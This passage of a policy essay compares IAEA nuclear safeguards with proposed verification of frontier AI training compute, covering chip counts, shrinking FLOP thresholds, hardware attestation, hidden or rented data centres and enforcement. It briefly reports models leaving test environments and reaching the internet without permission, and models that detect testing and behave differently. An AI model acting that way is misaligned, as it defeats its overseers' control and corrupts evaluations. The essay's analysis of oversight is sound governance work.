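The larger weakness is that a correct count of chips does not show what they computed. The same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a forbidden model at night. Chips also don't get used up, so a developer with 40,000 of them could complete in 360 days a training run that takes 160,000 chips 90 days. The count does limit how much computation a developer can do in a given time. With 20,000 chips of the same type, that run would take almost two years. An agency that trusted its inventory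 could therefore rule out some projects without knowing anything about the software.

### Computation

Proposals for compute thresholds would regulate the computation itself, usually measured as the total FLOP used in a training run. An inspector who doubts a figure for plutonium can measure the material again, but computation leaves nothing to remeasure, so a figure for last year's computation can only be checked against records.

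From outside, the inspector can estimate the computation used by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed, the share of that speed they achieve and the time they ran. The share achieved is uncertain, because chips spend much of a run waiting for data. An H100 is rated at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for the arithmetic common in training. If 160,000 of them ran for 90 days, the total would be about 3.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP at 30 per cent of that speed and 6.2 × 10²⁶ at 50 per cent. This range is far wider than the 1 per cent uncertainty at a reprocessing plant. If the legal limit were 5 × 10²⁶, the inspector could not tell from this estimate whether the building had exceeded it.

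The unit also needs a definition. The same chip can do roughly twice as many operations per second with less precise numbers, so a treaty that did not specify the precision would lead to disputes about what it limits. In their advice to AI specialists, Panda and McKeon call definitions "really annoying (and critical)".

The table applies the five properties that make nuclear accountancy work to each input.

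| Input | Does every frontier developer need it? | Is it hard to make? | Does taking it leave a shortage? | Can an inspector identify it? | Is there a stable dangerous amount? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium (for a bomb) | Yes, one or the other | Yes | Yes | Yes, by radiation and chemistry | Yes, by convention |
| Weights | Yes, to use a model | Costly to train, almost free to copy | No | Only an exact copy | No, and one copy is enough |
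| Algorithms | Yes | Costly to discover, cheap to learn | No | No | No |
| Data | Yes | Some of it | No | Partly | No |
| Chips | Yes, at present | Yes | Yes | Yes, by inspection and test | No, the number falls |
| Computation | Yes | Yes, it takes chips and power | It leaves no stock to check | Indirectly, from records and power use | No, the amount falls |

Chips pass every test but the last. The intangibility objection therefore holds for most of what goes into AI, but not for chips, the input defenders propose to count.

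### A threshold that shrinks

Consider a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 25 times Belfield's figure for GPT-4. Suppose that each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, about 40 per cent of an H100's rated speed. In 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations. The run therefore needs

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ 3.1 × 10²¹ ≈ 160,000 chips.

If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a developer can reach the same capability with about 54,000 chips after one year and about 18,000 after two. These figures assume that the chips don't improve. If they became twice as fast, 9,000 would be enough after two years. The nuclear equivalent would be a significant quantity that fell from 8 kg of plutonium to 2.7 kg after one year and 0.9 kg after two.

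Threefold a year is near the middle of the published estimates, which vary a good deal. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the computation needed to match a well-known 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. Anson Ho and colleagues' *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) put the halving time for language models at about eight months, with a range of five to 14. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, guessed in January 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year.

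| Estimate | Gain per year | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7 times | 96,000 | 57,000 |
| Ho and colleagues, slow end | 1.8 times | 89,000 | 49,000 |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 2.8 times | 57,000 | 20,000 |
| Amodei | 4 times | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Ho and colleagues, fast end | 5.3 times | 30,000 | 6,000 |

After two years, the highest and lowest figures differ almost tenfold. An agency could not simply choose a rate in advance and write it into a treaty.

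A later analysis qualifies these numbers and helps the defenders a little. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, used small models to test many of the improvements made between 2012 and 2023 and could account for only a small part of the supposed gain. Most of the rest came from a change in model design whose advantage grows with the size of the training run. Small developers may thus have gained much less than the averages suggest, and a hidden project would probably be small. But these studies mainly cover models from before 2024, so they provide little evidence about training methods adopted since.

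Defenders can also reply that the companies with the most chips use the same better algorithms, so whoever reaches a new capability first will probably still need an enormous site. A threshold would catch that first developer but miss those who follow some years later. In the example, the required number of chips falls to 10,000 in about two and a half years if efficiency triples annually, in nearly five years at the slow end of Ho's range, and in about 20 months at the fast end. Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue that export controls gain time, which governments must then decide how to use. The extra time may be worth the trouble, but nuclear safeguards were meant to last as long as the treaty.

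An agency could lower its threshold every year, but each time member states would have to agree, and the agency would have to inspect more companies, including many doing harmless work. Legislators have not agreed even on a starting threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, while California's 2025 law on frontier developers starts at 10²⁶. The European Commission can revise the EU's figure without a new law, but an international agency might never get that power, since the IAEA needs each state's consent even for small changes.

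### Reinforcement learning and heavy inference

A limit on the computing used in one training run made most sense when a developer did nearly all its computing in one long run and then released the result. Developers now add a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems in mathematics or programming, often many times each. Software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful ones more likely. A company can do this to an existing model in several rounds, months apart.

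Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and later spends another 1.5 × 10²⁶ on reinforcement learning. Neither run reaches a limit of 5 × 10²⁶, but the total of 5.5 × 10²⁶ exceeds it. Lawmakers can handle this simple case by counting later training toward the total, as California's law does. The total is harder to check when the company started with open weights from a foreign developer that kept no records an inspector could demand. Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's answers, is harder still to account for. The small model gains some of the ability that the large one's computation produced, but its own training run may be tiny.

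Reinforcement learning also looks different from outside. Much of the computing goes into generating attempts, which is inference, the same work chips do when they serve customers. The machines doing this work do not need to exchange data as constantly as those in a conventional training run. An inspector watching for one large, tightly connected cluster may therefore see what resembles an ordinary commercial service.

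Inference also weakens the threshold. After training has finished, a developer can get better results from many current models by using more computation on each problem, either to generate a long chain of reasoning before answering or to produce many answers and select the best. It can also run thousands of copies at once. A cap on training limits none of this. In the incidents that LaRoche and Panda mention in the text that Minval carried, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta left their test environments and gained access to the internet without permission. Those models were already running, and an inspector who knew how many FLOP had gone into their training would have learned little about whether the test environment was secure.

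The obvious alternative to the proxy is to test what a model can do. But participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable described models as "spiky", very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, and said the science of evaluating them was still at an early stage. A capability test also needs a finished or partly finished model, so it comes after much of the computing that the agency might have wanted to stop. Still, it measures something closer to the danger, and a compute threshold could serve as a rough rule for deciding which developers must have their models tested. The threshold would then have a more limited role than the significant quantity has for plutonium, and changes in algorithms would undermine it less.

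### Few suppliers, large sites

Defenders need chips to be countable enough for oversight, even if they are harder to count than plutonium. Their best evidence is the supply chain. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that one company, TSMC of Taiwan, dominates production of the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and Nvidia dominates the design. Belfield's scheme relies on this concentration.

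Klyman and Piliero reject most of the nuclear analogy but agree with its defenders on this point. They see the need for finite physical inputs as the one fortunate similarity between the two technologies, and conclude that governments can control who builds cutting-edge models by controlling chips. But they think it is nearly impossible to prevent a model's misuse or spread once somebody has built it.

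Horowitz and Kahn reply that the concentration is temporary, and Huawei already designs AI chips that Chinese factories make. They add that open models only slightly behind the best may be good enough for most businesses, criminals and armed forces. If so, states will have less reason to amass restricted chips, and controlling them will achieve less.

These are good arguments against an export cartel, and so against Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement, but weaker ones against inspection. The IAEA does not need a monopoly on centrifuges to count uranium in a country that builds its own. If China joined an agreement and made its own chips, inspectors could visit its factories and record their output in the same register as TSMC's. They could match each factory's reported sales against the buyers' reported receipts, as the IAEA does with nuclear shipments. Chips sold before the register existed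 would be a serious gap, and smuggling shows that some owners would not report them.

Defenders also point to the size of AI infrastructure. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), a commentary on arms control and AI, calls the monitoring of training compute "moderately transparent" because outsiders can see data centres and their power supplies. The spending is conspicuous too. The roundtable's summary compares more than $400 billion of current investment in AI data centres with less than $50 billion for the Manhattan Project.

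Falling chip requirements undermine this argument as well. If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the run in the example needs some 225 megawatts. With efficiency tripling each year, the same capability takes 75 megawatts after one year and 25 after two, which is what an ordinary commercial data centre uses. So although a site's size is a good sign of work at the frontier, it is a poor sign of work that was at the frontier two years ago.

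### What the hardware can report

An inspector would need information from the machines to learn what a known site is doing. Some of it already exists, because data centre operators record which customer used which chips, and for how long, to bill customers and repair faults. Daley suggests that an agreement could compel operators to hand over these logs. A dishonest operator could falsify them, however.

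Some current chips can also prove a few facts about themselves. Nvidia's H100 contains a secret key that it can use to sign a statement that it is a genuine chip running approved low-level software. Nvidia built this "attestation" so that customers could trust machines in someone else's building with private data. In December 2025 the company announced optional software that reports the location, power use and activity of chips to their owner. Nvidia did not design these tools to show an inspector whether a chip was being used for a forbidden training run, or to withstand attack by a government that has the chip in its own laboratory.

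Hardware that could show how it has been used is still a design. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that each chip occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in its memory, while the developer keeps a record of how it trained the model. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips and ask the developer to show which declared run each one came from. They could then repeat short stretches of the training to check the developer's record. As with counting servers, a modest sample could expose a large undeclared run, provided that the inspectors had a complete list of chips to sample from and nobody had altered the recording software. In August 2026 Daley still described hardware that proves how it has been used, without disclosing the training process, as "a further step".

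Daley's test case is an agreement between the United States and China to declare every run above a set amount of computation on listed chips. Companies would keep tamper-evident records, and a joint secretariat would compare them with chip inventories. He warns that the familiar problems of verification make each other worse here. More detailed records give more assurance but expose more secrets. Better AI tools do not remove this tradeoff, because they help an analyst find both evidence of cheating in a log and details of how the rival trains its models.

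China has already shown how it may react to monitoring built into American chips. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, after members of the US Congress proposed that exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. Nuclear inspectors avoid part of this problem because they bring their own seals and cameras, which are simple enough for specialists from both sides to examine. An H100 chip, with 80 billion transistors, would be much harder to examine.

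## Could inspectors find hidden or dispersed computing, and would they be let in?

Inspectors would have a fair chance of finding an undeclared site large enough to train a frontier model, although the first clue would probably come from a government's satellites or informants rather than from inspections. They would have a poor chance of finding a smaller project. Getting inside a site could also be difficult, because the records that show whether a company kept to a limit can also reveal its trade secrets and its government's military work.

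### Two ways for a declaration to be wrong

A state can mislead the IAEA by misreporting what is at a declared site or by not declaring a site at all. A declaration is "correct" if everything in it is accurate and "complete" if it omits nothing. Material accountancy tests correctness, but the figures could be accurate at every declared plant while the state operated an undeclared one.

In March 1995, the IAEA's Board of Governors endorsed the position that inspectors should verify "the correctness and completeness of States' declarations" under comprehensive safeguards agreements (quoted in IAEA 2013). The established legal view is that these agreements had always given the agency this duty, although the agency still has to answer occasional challenges.

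Completeness is much harder to check than correctness, which inspectors can test by going to a known address with a list of what should be there. To test completeness, they have to search a country for something that may not exist, and finding nothing does not prove that nothing is hidden.

An AI agency would have both tasks, but some of the verification tools in development help only with the first. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification Tech* (2026) describes two. Lucid Computing is writing software that would run in a protected part of an AI chip and report whether the chip is training a model. Amodo Design would repeat parts of a computation to check that a data centre is running the model its owner claims. Neither method would detect training in a data centre inspectors did not know about.

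### Iraq's second programme

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969 and admitted inspectors. *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992) describes what they missed. Thorne worked in the agency's safeguards department and led one of the missions after the 1991 Gulf War. Before the war, inspectors went twice a year to the Tuwaitha research centre, where Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These took up little more than a quarter of the site. Newspapers had speculated for years about secret work, but the agency had no hard information.

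In April 1991 the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything usable for nuclear weapons, and authorised the IAEA to inspect any known or suspected site. The first team arrived in May and located most of the material that had been under safeguards. But someone had stripped the bombed buildings of equipment, wrecked some of them further after the bombing and covered the traces with debris. At another site, Tarmiya, the inspectors noticed an enormous electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets. Iraq said the plant made transformers, but making transformers would not have required either.

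Soon after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. Experts who had worked on the Manhattan Project studied the pictures from Tarmiya, and it emerged that Iraq had been enriching uranium with calutrons, machines that separate isotopes with huge magnets. The United States had dropped the method decades earlier. The second team went to look for the magnets, but guards kept it out of a military camp for three days, and by then the equipment was gone. The inspectors arrived at the next camp unannounced. While officials argued at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving through the back. Colleagues chased it and photographed nearly a hundred heavy vehicles carrying the equipment.

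In July Iraq admitted to three enrichment methods and to nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. A later team found papers on weapon design, organisation charts and payrolls in two buildings in Baghdad. Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for days to try to get the documents back.

Even this was not the whole programme. Iraq released much more about its centrifuges and bomb design after Lieutenant-General Hussein Kamel left the country in August 1995, according to a guide by the Federation of American Scientists. A follow-up IAEA report confirmed the agency's long-held belief that the centrifuge work had taken place in a suburb of Baghdad, not at Tuwaitha as Iraq had declared. A text published by the Acronym Institute shows that the agency was still uncertain in December 1998 how far Iraq had got with weapon design and centrifuges. By then the inspectors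 had been given more than seven years to find out, with far greater powers than any AI agency is likely to get.

### The Additional Protocol

The IAEA responded with a reform effort called Programme 93+2. Its staff divided measures for finding undeclared work into those that existing agreements allowed and those that seemed to need new legal authority. The second group became the Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved in May 1997.

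According to an IAEA booklet, a state that accepts the protocol gives the agency an "expanded declaration" covering all aspects of its nuclear fuel cycle. The declaration therefore includes activities that involve no nuclear material, such as making centrifuge parts. Inspectors also get "complementary access", usually at 24 hours' notice, to any place on a nuclear site and other locations the state has listed. They can ask to go elsewhere to take samples, but they still cannot go anywhere they like at any time.

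The agency uses these powers sparingly. In 2014 it made 78 complementary access visits, compared with more than 2,700 ordinary inspections and design checks, according to the IAEA (2015). States can also decline the protocol. In 2018, 129 of the 174 states with comprehensive agreements had it in force, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018*.

Environmental sampling is the technical half of the reform. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories search the cloths for specks of uranium or plutonium and measure their isotopes. Specks too small to see can show that someone enriched uranium beyond the declared level. Removing them all from a building is very hard, so inspectors can learn about past activity.

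AI computing leaves nothing like the distinctive traces of nuclear material. Once an owner has removed 10,000 servers from a hall, no residue of what they computed remains. Inspectors who arrived a month late might find cooling pipes and a large electricity connection, which would show that the building could have housed a training run, but not that it did. Afina and Lewis were right to stress the traces that nuclear material leaves. Their absence in AI matters more for finding secret work than for checking declared sites, where owners keep records.

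### The Syrian reactor

Syria again showed the limits of the older system. Bashar al-Assad's government secretly built a reactor in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor and, according to US intelligence, had help from North Korea. The public learned of the site only after Israeli aircraft destroyed it in September 2007. *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (Davenport, 2026) describes how the government denied any secret nuclear work, obstructed the agency's investigation and cleared the site. Samples that inspectors took there before Assad's fall indicated that uranium had been present. The Board found Syria in breach of its obligations in June 2011 and reported it to the Security Council, but the investigation stayed open.

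The investigation moved forward only because the government changed. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and in July 2026 the new authorities told the agency about a hidden store of uranium. ABC News' *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (2026) reports that inspectors had to tear down walls to reach it. They verified about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods. In September Grossi announced that the reactor was a type that is very efficient at producing material for weapons. It was also nearly complete when Israel bombed it, according to Al-Monitor's *Secret Assad-era Syrian nuclear reactor was almost complete* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Board Wraps up Probe into Syria’s Past Secret Nuclear Activities* (2026) reports that the Board then voted unanimously to end the investigation.

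A foreign air force acted nineteen years before inspectors could establish the facts. A reactor is a large building that needs cooling water and tonnes of uranium, so the case is a discouraging precedent for hopes that an agency will notice large buildings by itself. It does not test the Additional Protocol, because Assad's government never brought one into force.

Baker finds no known major failure in the system that combines the protocol with a comprehensive agreement. He also notes that the programmes missed by weaker safeguards never produced weapons, because others discovered the programmes or the states abandoned them first. The record is encouraging but thin, because it includes at most a few known attempts to cheat and would omit any that nobody detected.

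Baker says the IAEA finds secret nuclear sites with the help of national intelligence agencies, which volunteer tips. The IAEA adds its own limited information, and inspectors then investigate the suspect site. An AI agency would need similar tips, mostly from the United States and China about each other. Each would have reason to hide how it got its information, as in Iraq, where governments gave inspectors only edited versions of their intelligence.

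### What would give away an undeclared data centre

The electricity supply at Tarmiya is the clue in the Iraqi case most relevant to finding hidden computing. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates power monitoring as usable today for rough detection. Utilities already meter large sites. Infrared images can reveal a data centre's heat, and analysts can estimate its electricity use and, from that, roughly how much computation it performs.

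These signs depend on scale. BLOOM, a language model from 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training, roughly the demand of a large office building, which would not attract an analyst's attention. The training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP considered earlier would draw about 225 megawatts, 1,500 times as much, and its site would need its own substation.

Inspectors cannot tell from electricity use alone what the machines are doing. Climate simulations and financial models also run on large computers, and Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm. Software can help distinguish the jobs if inspectors also have data from inside the site. In one set of tests, it identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody in those tests was trying to deceive the software.

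Even without deception, such accuracy would produce many false leads. If 10 of every 1,000 large computing jobs were undeclared training runs, and the software misjudged 5 per cent of jobs of either kind, it would flag nine or ten of the undeclared runs and about 50 innocent jobs. Roughly five out of six alarms would be false. Inspectors could use the flags to decide where to look next, but could not accuse anyone on the basis of a flag alone.

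Chip shipments would provide a separate clue. An agency with a register of all advanced chips could compare the number sold with the number it had located. The gap would indicate how large a hidden project might be, but not where it was. As at a reprocessing plant, even a small percentage gap could matter because the total stock is so large. If the register listed 10 million chips, a 1 per cent gap would be 100,000 chips.

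Staff may be the best source. Training a frontier model takes skilled people, who change jobs, publish papers and talk to former colleagues. If several well-known researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same town, they would attract an intelligence agency's attention. Free Times reports that researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, want at least six layers of verification, including staff interviews and whistleblower protection. The payroll records in Baghdad and Hussein Kamel's defection from Iraq support using staff as a source. However, whistleblowers run much greater risks in authoritarian countries, so this source would probably reveal more about American companies than Chinese ones.

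All of these clues take time to gather, and a training run may last only 90 days. Daley points out that if an agency detects a forbidden run after the developer has trained and copied the model, it provides "information, not a warning". Inspectors would do better to look for the building, because putting it up takes longer than training the model.

### Several sites, rented chips and smuggled chips

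Developers can split a training run between sites. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained its largest Gemini model across several data centres. Splitting a frontier run does little to hide it, because the total chips and electricity needed stay about the same, and fast links between large sites are conspicuous. But an agency that set a reporting threshold by cluster size would have to decide when two linked buildings count as one cluster. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set such a threshold at 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at their rated speed.

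Training over the ordinary internet, with small groups of machines that belong to different owners, would be harder to see. The company Prime Intellect showed in 2024 that it was possible when it trained a model called INTELLECT-1 with computers on three continents. By the usual rule of thumb (six operations for each weight and each unit of text), a model with 10 billion weights trained on a trillion units takes

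6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP.

That is about 1/8,000 of 5 × 10²⁶. The gap has probably narrowed since, but this evidence suggests the method would undermine limits on modest runs long before it undermined a limit on the largest.

Critics worry about rented computing because a customer can train a model without owning chips or a data centre. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in South-East Asia, where they could use Nvidia chips that they could not import into China. Such renting can be legal, but a treaty between the United States and China would leave out much Chinese training unless the host countries also took part, as Daley acknowledges.

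But when a data centre is rented, the cloud company has billing records of its use. The run in the example takes 160,000 chips for 90 days, or about 346 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, it would cost nearly $700 million. Few suppliers could provide that much computing, and any that did would know who the customer was. Smaller customers are harder to track because, as Ansari notes, each company's records cover only its own machines and nobody adds them up across providers. Requiring cloud companies to verify their customers' identities would help. Ansari considers such rules fairly easy for each company to follow but hard to coordinate.

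Smuggling is the most serious of the three for an inspector, since smuggled chips may go to owners who will never report them. Outsiders know little about its scale. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

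If one project obtained all 140,000 smuggled chips, and they were as fast as H100s, it could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 103 days. A run ten times larger would take almost three years, by which time competitors would have overtaken it. Because the chips went to many buyers, even the smaller run is unlikely unless a government collected them, but safeguards are meant to detect cheating by governments. A limit on only the very largest runs could therefore still hold despite smuggling on this scale. A determined state might be able to secretly exceed a limit set near 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and very probably could exceed one set far below that. China's own chip production adds to the problem if inspectors cannot enter the factories.

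Better algorithms make inspection harder, because developers no longer need a training run that inspectors can find to reach a given capability. Daley treats this as a different problem from detecting a hidden cluster or accounting for a divided run, because the developer need not break the limit.

### Why inspection exposes secrets

Even if inspectors know exactly where to go, governments may refuse to let them in for a reason that has little to do with cheating. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's explanation of why arms control is so rare. A state will not accept a limit unless it can see that its rival is obeying, but the access that would reassure the rival may also expose weaknesses for it to exploit in a later crisis or war. The needs for verification and secrecy hardly conflict if satellites can provide enough information from outside. They conflict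 most where inspectors have to enter sites used for both permitted and forbidden work.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why some technologies are harder to inspect than others. It depends on how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civilian use, and on how far the technology is integrated into ordinary industry. Fixed missile silos are easy on both counts because they are large, stay in place and look like nothing else. Biotechnology is difficult on both because a fermenter may make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets unrelated to weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspectorate, which Daley blames partly on ordinary politics, including quarrels over export controls.

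A data centre used for AI training is as easy to see as a missile silo, but the work inside is as hard to classify as what a fermenter is making. The same cluster may be used for commercial services, research, intelligence analysis and military support. To confirm that a declared training run stayed below a threshold, an inspector might ask how many chips there are, how they are connected, how heavily they are used and what they are training. The answers would also reveal how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading company trains its models.

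Nuclear plants have secrets too, but inspectors can usually check what they need to without learning them. An inspector can measure the weight and isotopes of the plutonium in a can, for example, and learn little about how the operator made it. In AI, the best evidence about a training run is a detailed record of it, which may be the most valuable secret at the site.

Remote sensors and automatic analysis reduce the need for visits, but Daley warns that better analysis uncovers secrets as well as cheating. This applies even to sparse data. An inspectorate that receives only brief confirmations from a laboratory could use AI to infer from their timing how often the laboratory runs experiments. Records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing is. Even a narrow report might reveal when the next model is due if it is combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and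 published papers. The inspected state also has to consider what a rival with better tools could extract from the same stored data in five years.

Daley expects a vicious circle in which a state that fears such inferences provides less data, its rival becomes less sure that it is complying and asks for more access, and the first state becomes more afraid. Domestic opponents of the treaty then cite the remaining uncertainty as proof that nobody can verify it. A better monitoring system can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

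This argument draws on arms control history rather than evidence about AI, since no two states have tried such an agreement. Its first step seems sound, because intelligence agencies do combine scraps of data. It is less clear that the cycle must continue, because a government could decide that it gains more from seeing its rival's work than it loses by showing its own, as American and Soviet leaders eventually did with missiles.

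### Secrets that belong to companies

The IAEA makes its agreements with states, and each state must ensure that the companies running its nuclear plants cooperate. In AI, companies have most of what an inspector would want to see. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that nearly 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power is in private hands. Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, describe the leading laboratories as powerful actors that can alter global security faster than governments and international bodies can write rules.

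Private firms also run nuclear plants, and inspectors visit them, so private ownership alone does not invalidate the comparison. But a government may not know about every training run in its territory, so it could submit an incomplete declaration without lying. The governments of Iraq and Syria, by contrast, knew about the sites they left off their declarations. Belfield therefore has good reason to insist on national reporting rules before an international agency.

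Companies could also lose trade secrets that governments may not care about. An inspector who learned an unpublished training method and later joined a competitor would harm the first company even if no state gained a military advantage. In Daley's scheme, national law would require laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large clusters to keep the records. He warns that these groups have different secrets and incentives, which would make it harder to agree on what to hand over.

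### Measuring isotopes and judging models

Nuclear inspection takes considerable skill, but the instruments measure something definite. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) gives the example of the Soviet SS-20 missile, which the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned. The SS-20 shared its first stage with the SS-25, which the treaty did not ban, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons. Outside inspectors cannot, however, tell from an AI model's weights or code whether it would escalate a conflict or carry out an order it was supposed to refuse. Researchers are studying what happens inside these models but have not produced methods that the whole field accepts.

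*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) builds a general argument on the same difficulty, which is that oversight presupposes an overseer who can independently evaluate the thing overseen. The US Food and Drug Administration can still do this for the AI medical devices it reviews, because most are narrow systems and none of the more than 1,250 it had authorised by early 2025 used generative AI. Frontier models are harder to evaluate because some can detect that they are being tested and behave differently, which a can of plutonium cannot do when an inspector measures it. Rost argues that full access to the weights and training records does not solve this problem.

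Rost's comparison of six oversight systems is one person's judgment, and he says the comparison cannot separate the effect of more capable AI from that of weaker institutions. But his basic point does not depend on his ratings and would apply to any agency that had to certify a model as safe.

Qualified inspectors would also be hard to recruit. Most of the researchers who can evaluate frontier systems work for the companies that build them, according to Hatheway, and nearly 70 per cent of people with new doctorates in AI go straight into the private sector. The IAEA also had to borrow experts in 1991, when governments supplied specialists in enrichment and weapons for its first team of 35 in Iraq. An AI agency that borrowed experts from industry would send one company's employees to examine another's secrets. It could hire its own experts instead, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done.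 The institute tests frontier models before their release, but only with the developers' agreement.

Counting chips and checking electricity logs require none of this skill. An agency that enforced only a compute limit would need engineers and auditors, who are easier to find. It would avoid the problem of judging models because it would not examine how they behave.

### What the defenders reply

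Baker thinks that states could manage the fear of spying with enough preparation. Nearly all governments have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The address of a data centre is no more sensitive than these locations. States have also accepted inspectors and their equipment close to secret work. Baker's optimism depends on engineers first developing ways to inspect AI chips without exposing data and software. He also conceded in 2023 that governments cared less about AI security than about nuclear weapons and so would tolerate less intrusion.

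"Managed access" is one established way to let inspectors in while protecting commercial secrets. Under the Additional Protocol, a state may cover equipment, switch off screens or choose the inspectors' route, as long as the inspectors can still answer the question they came with. In the early 1980s, enrichment companies did not want outsiders to learn how their centrifuges worked, so six governments, the IAEA and Europe's nuclear inspectorate settled on a limited number of short-notice visits to the centrifuge halls. That is a good precedent for counting chips in a data centre, but a weaker one for checking what the chips computed, which an inspector can't learn by walking through the room.

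Defenders propose cryptographic records that would prove a run had stayed below the limit and reveal nothing else about it. Daley wants any such system to be "filterable", meaning that the inspected country could check for itself what inspectors had collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but calls it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state. Ansari reports estimates of 18 months to four years to develop the required chip features and another four years to spread them widely. If work had begun in the spring of 2026, the system would be ready between late 2031 and 2034, though older chips without the features would still be in use.

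The third reply is to expect less of verification. Ansari argues that monitoring hardware need not be impossible to defeat, as long as it shows when someone has tampered with it, as an IAEA seal does. Daley would have the two powers warn each other of very large runs, which would make surprises less likely without capping what either may build. Panda and McKeon see a similar benefit in nuclear verification. They say governments tend to plan for the worst when they are unsure what an adversary can do, and that good verification helps them avoid this.

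Imperfect monitoring can provide considerable warning given enough time. If inspectors and intelligence agencies together have a 20 per cent chance each month of noticing a secret project, and the months are independent, their chance of catching it during a 90-day training run is 1 − 0.8³, or 49 per cent. If they can also notice the site during 15 months of construction beforehand, the chance rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁸, or 98 per cent. These figures are too high, because a site that inspectors overlook one month is likely to escape them the next for the same reason. A project in an existing building would also involve no construction for them to notice.

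How much uncertainty to accept in verification is a political choice. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from technical measurements. They failed to agree, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. Daley draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of these disputes, in which supporters and opponents of a ban interpreted the same technical evidence differently depending on how much risk they would tolerate.

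Both sides would have to want even a modest exchange of warnings, and Daley thinks they could if neither expects a small lead in AI to last. A government that believes being first would bring a permanent advantage will want to keep its largest training runs secret, even if inspection technology improves.

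## What happens when a state refuses or the major powers disagree?

The IAEA cannot punish a state that refuses inspection. Its inspectors can report the refusal, and its Board of Governors can declare the state in breach and refer the case to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a response. The United States and China are both permanent members, so an AI agency that copied this procedure could not enforce anything against the two countries it would most need to check.

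### From the inspectors to the Security Council

Under Article XII of the IAEA's Statute, inspectors report a breach to the director general, who passes the report to the Board. The Board's 35 governments vote on whether the state is in "non-compliance" and call on it to correct the breach. The Board must also report the breach to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state does nothing, the agency can withdraw its aid and equipment, and the other members can suspend the state's membership rights, but these penalties affect only a state that wants something from the agency.

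Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA's Board may go to the Security Council once it finds that the agency cannot verify that no nuclear material has been diverted. It does not need proof that anyone is building a bomb. Denying inspectors access to evidence therefore does not protect a government from referral. This rule would be worth copying for AI, because inspectors who could not prove that a secret training run took place could still report that a company had kept them out.

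The IAEA's Board is a political body and can delay reporting non-compliance to the Security Council. ABP Live's *Iran, The IAEA And The Security Council* (2026) points out that the Statute requires the report but sets no deadline. In Iran's case, the Board found non-compliance in June 2025, postponed the report three times and made it in September 2026. A developer could complete five consecutive 90-day AI training runs in those 15 months.

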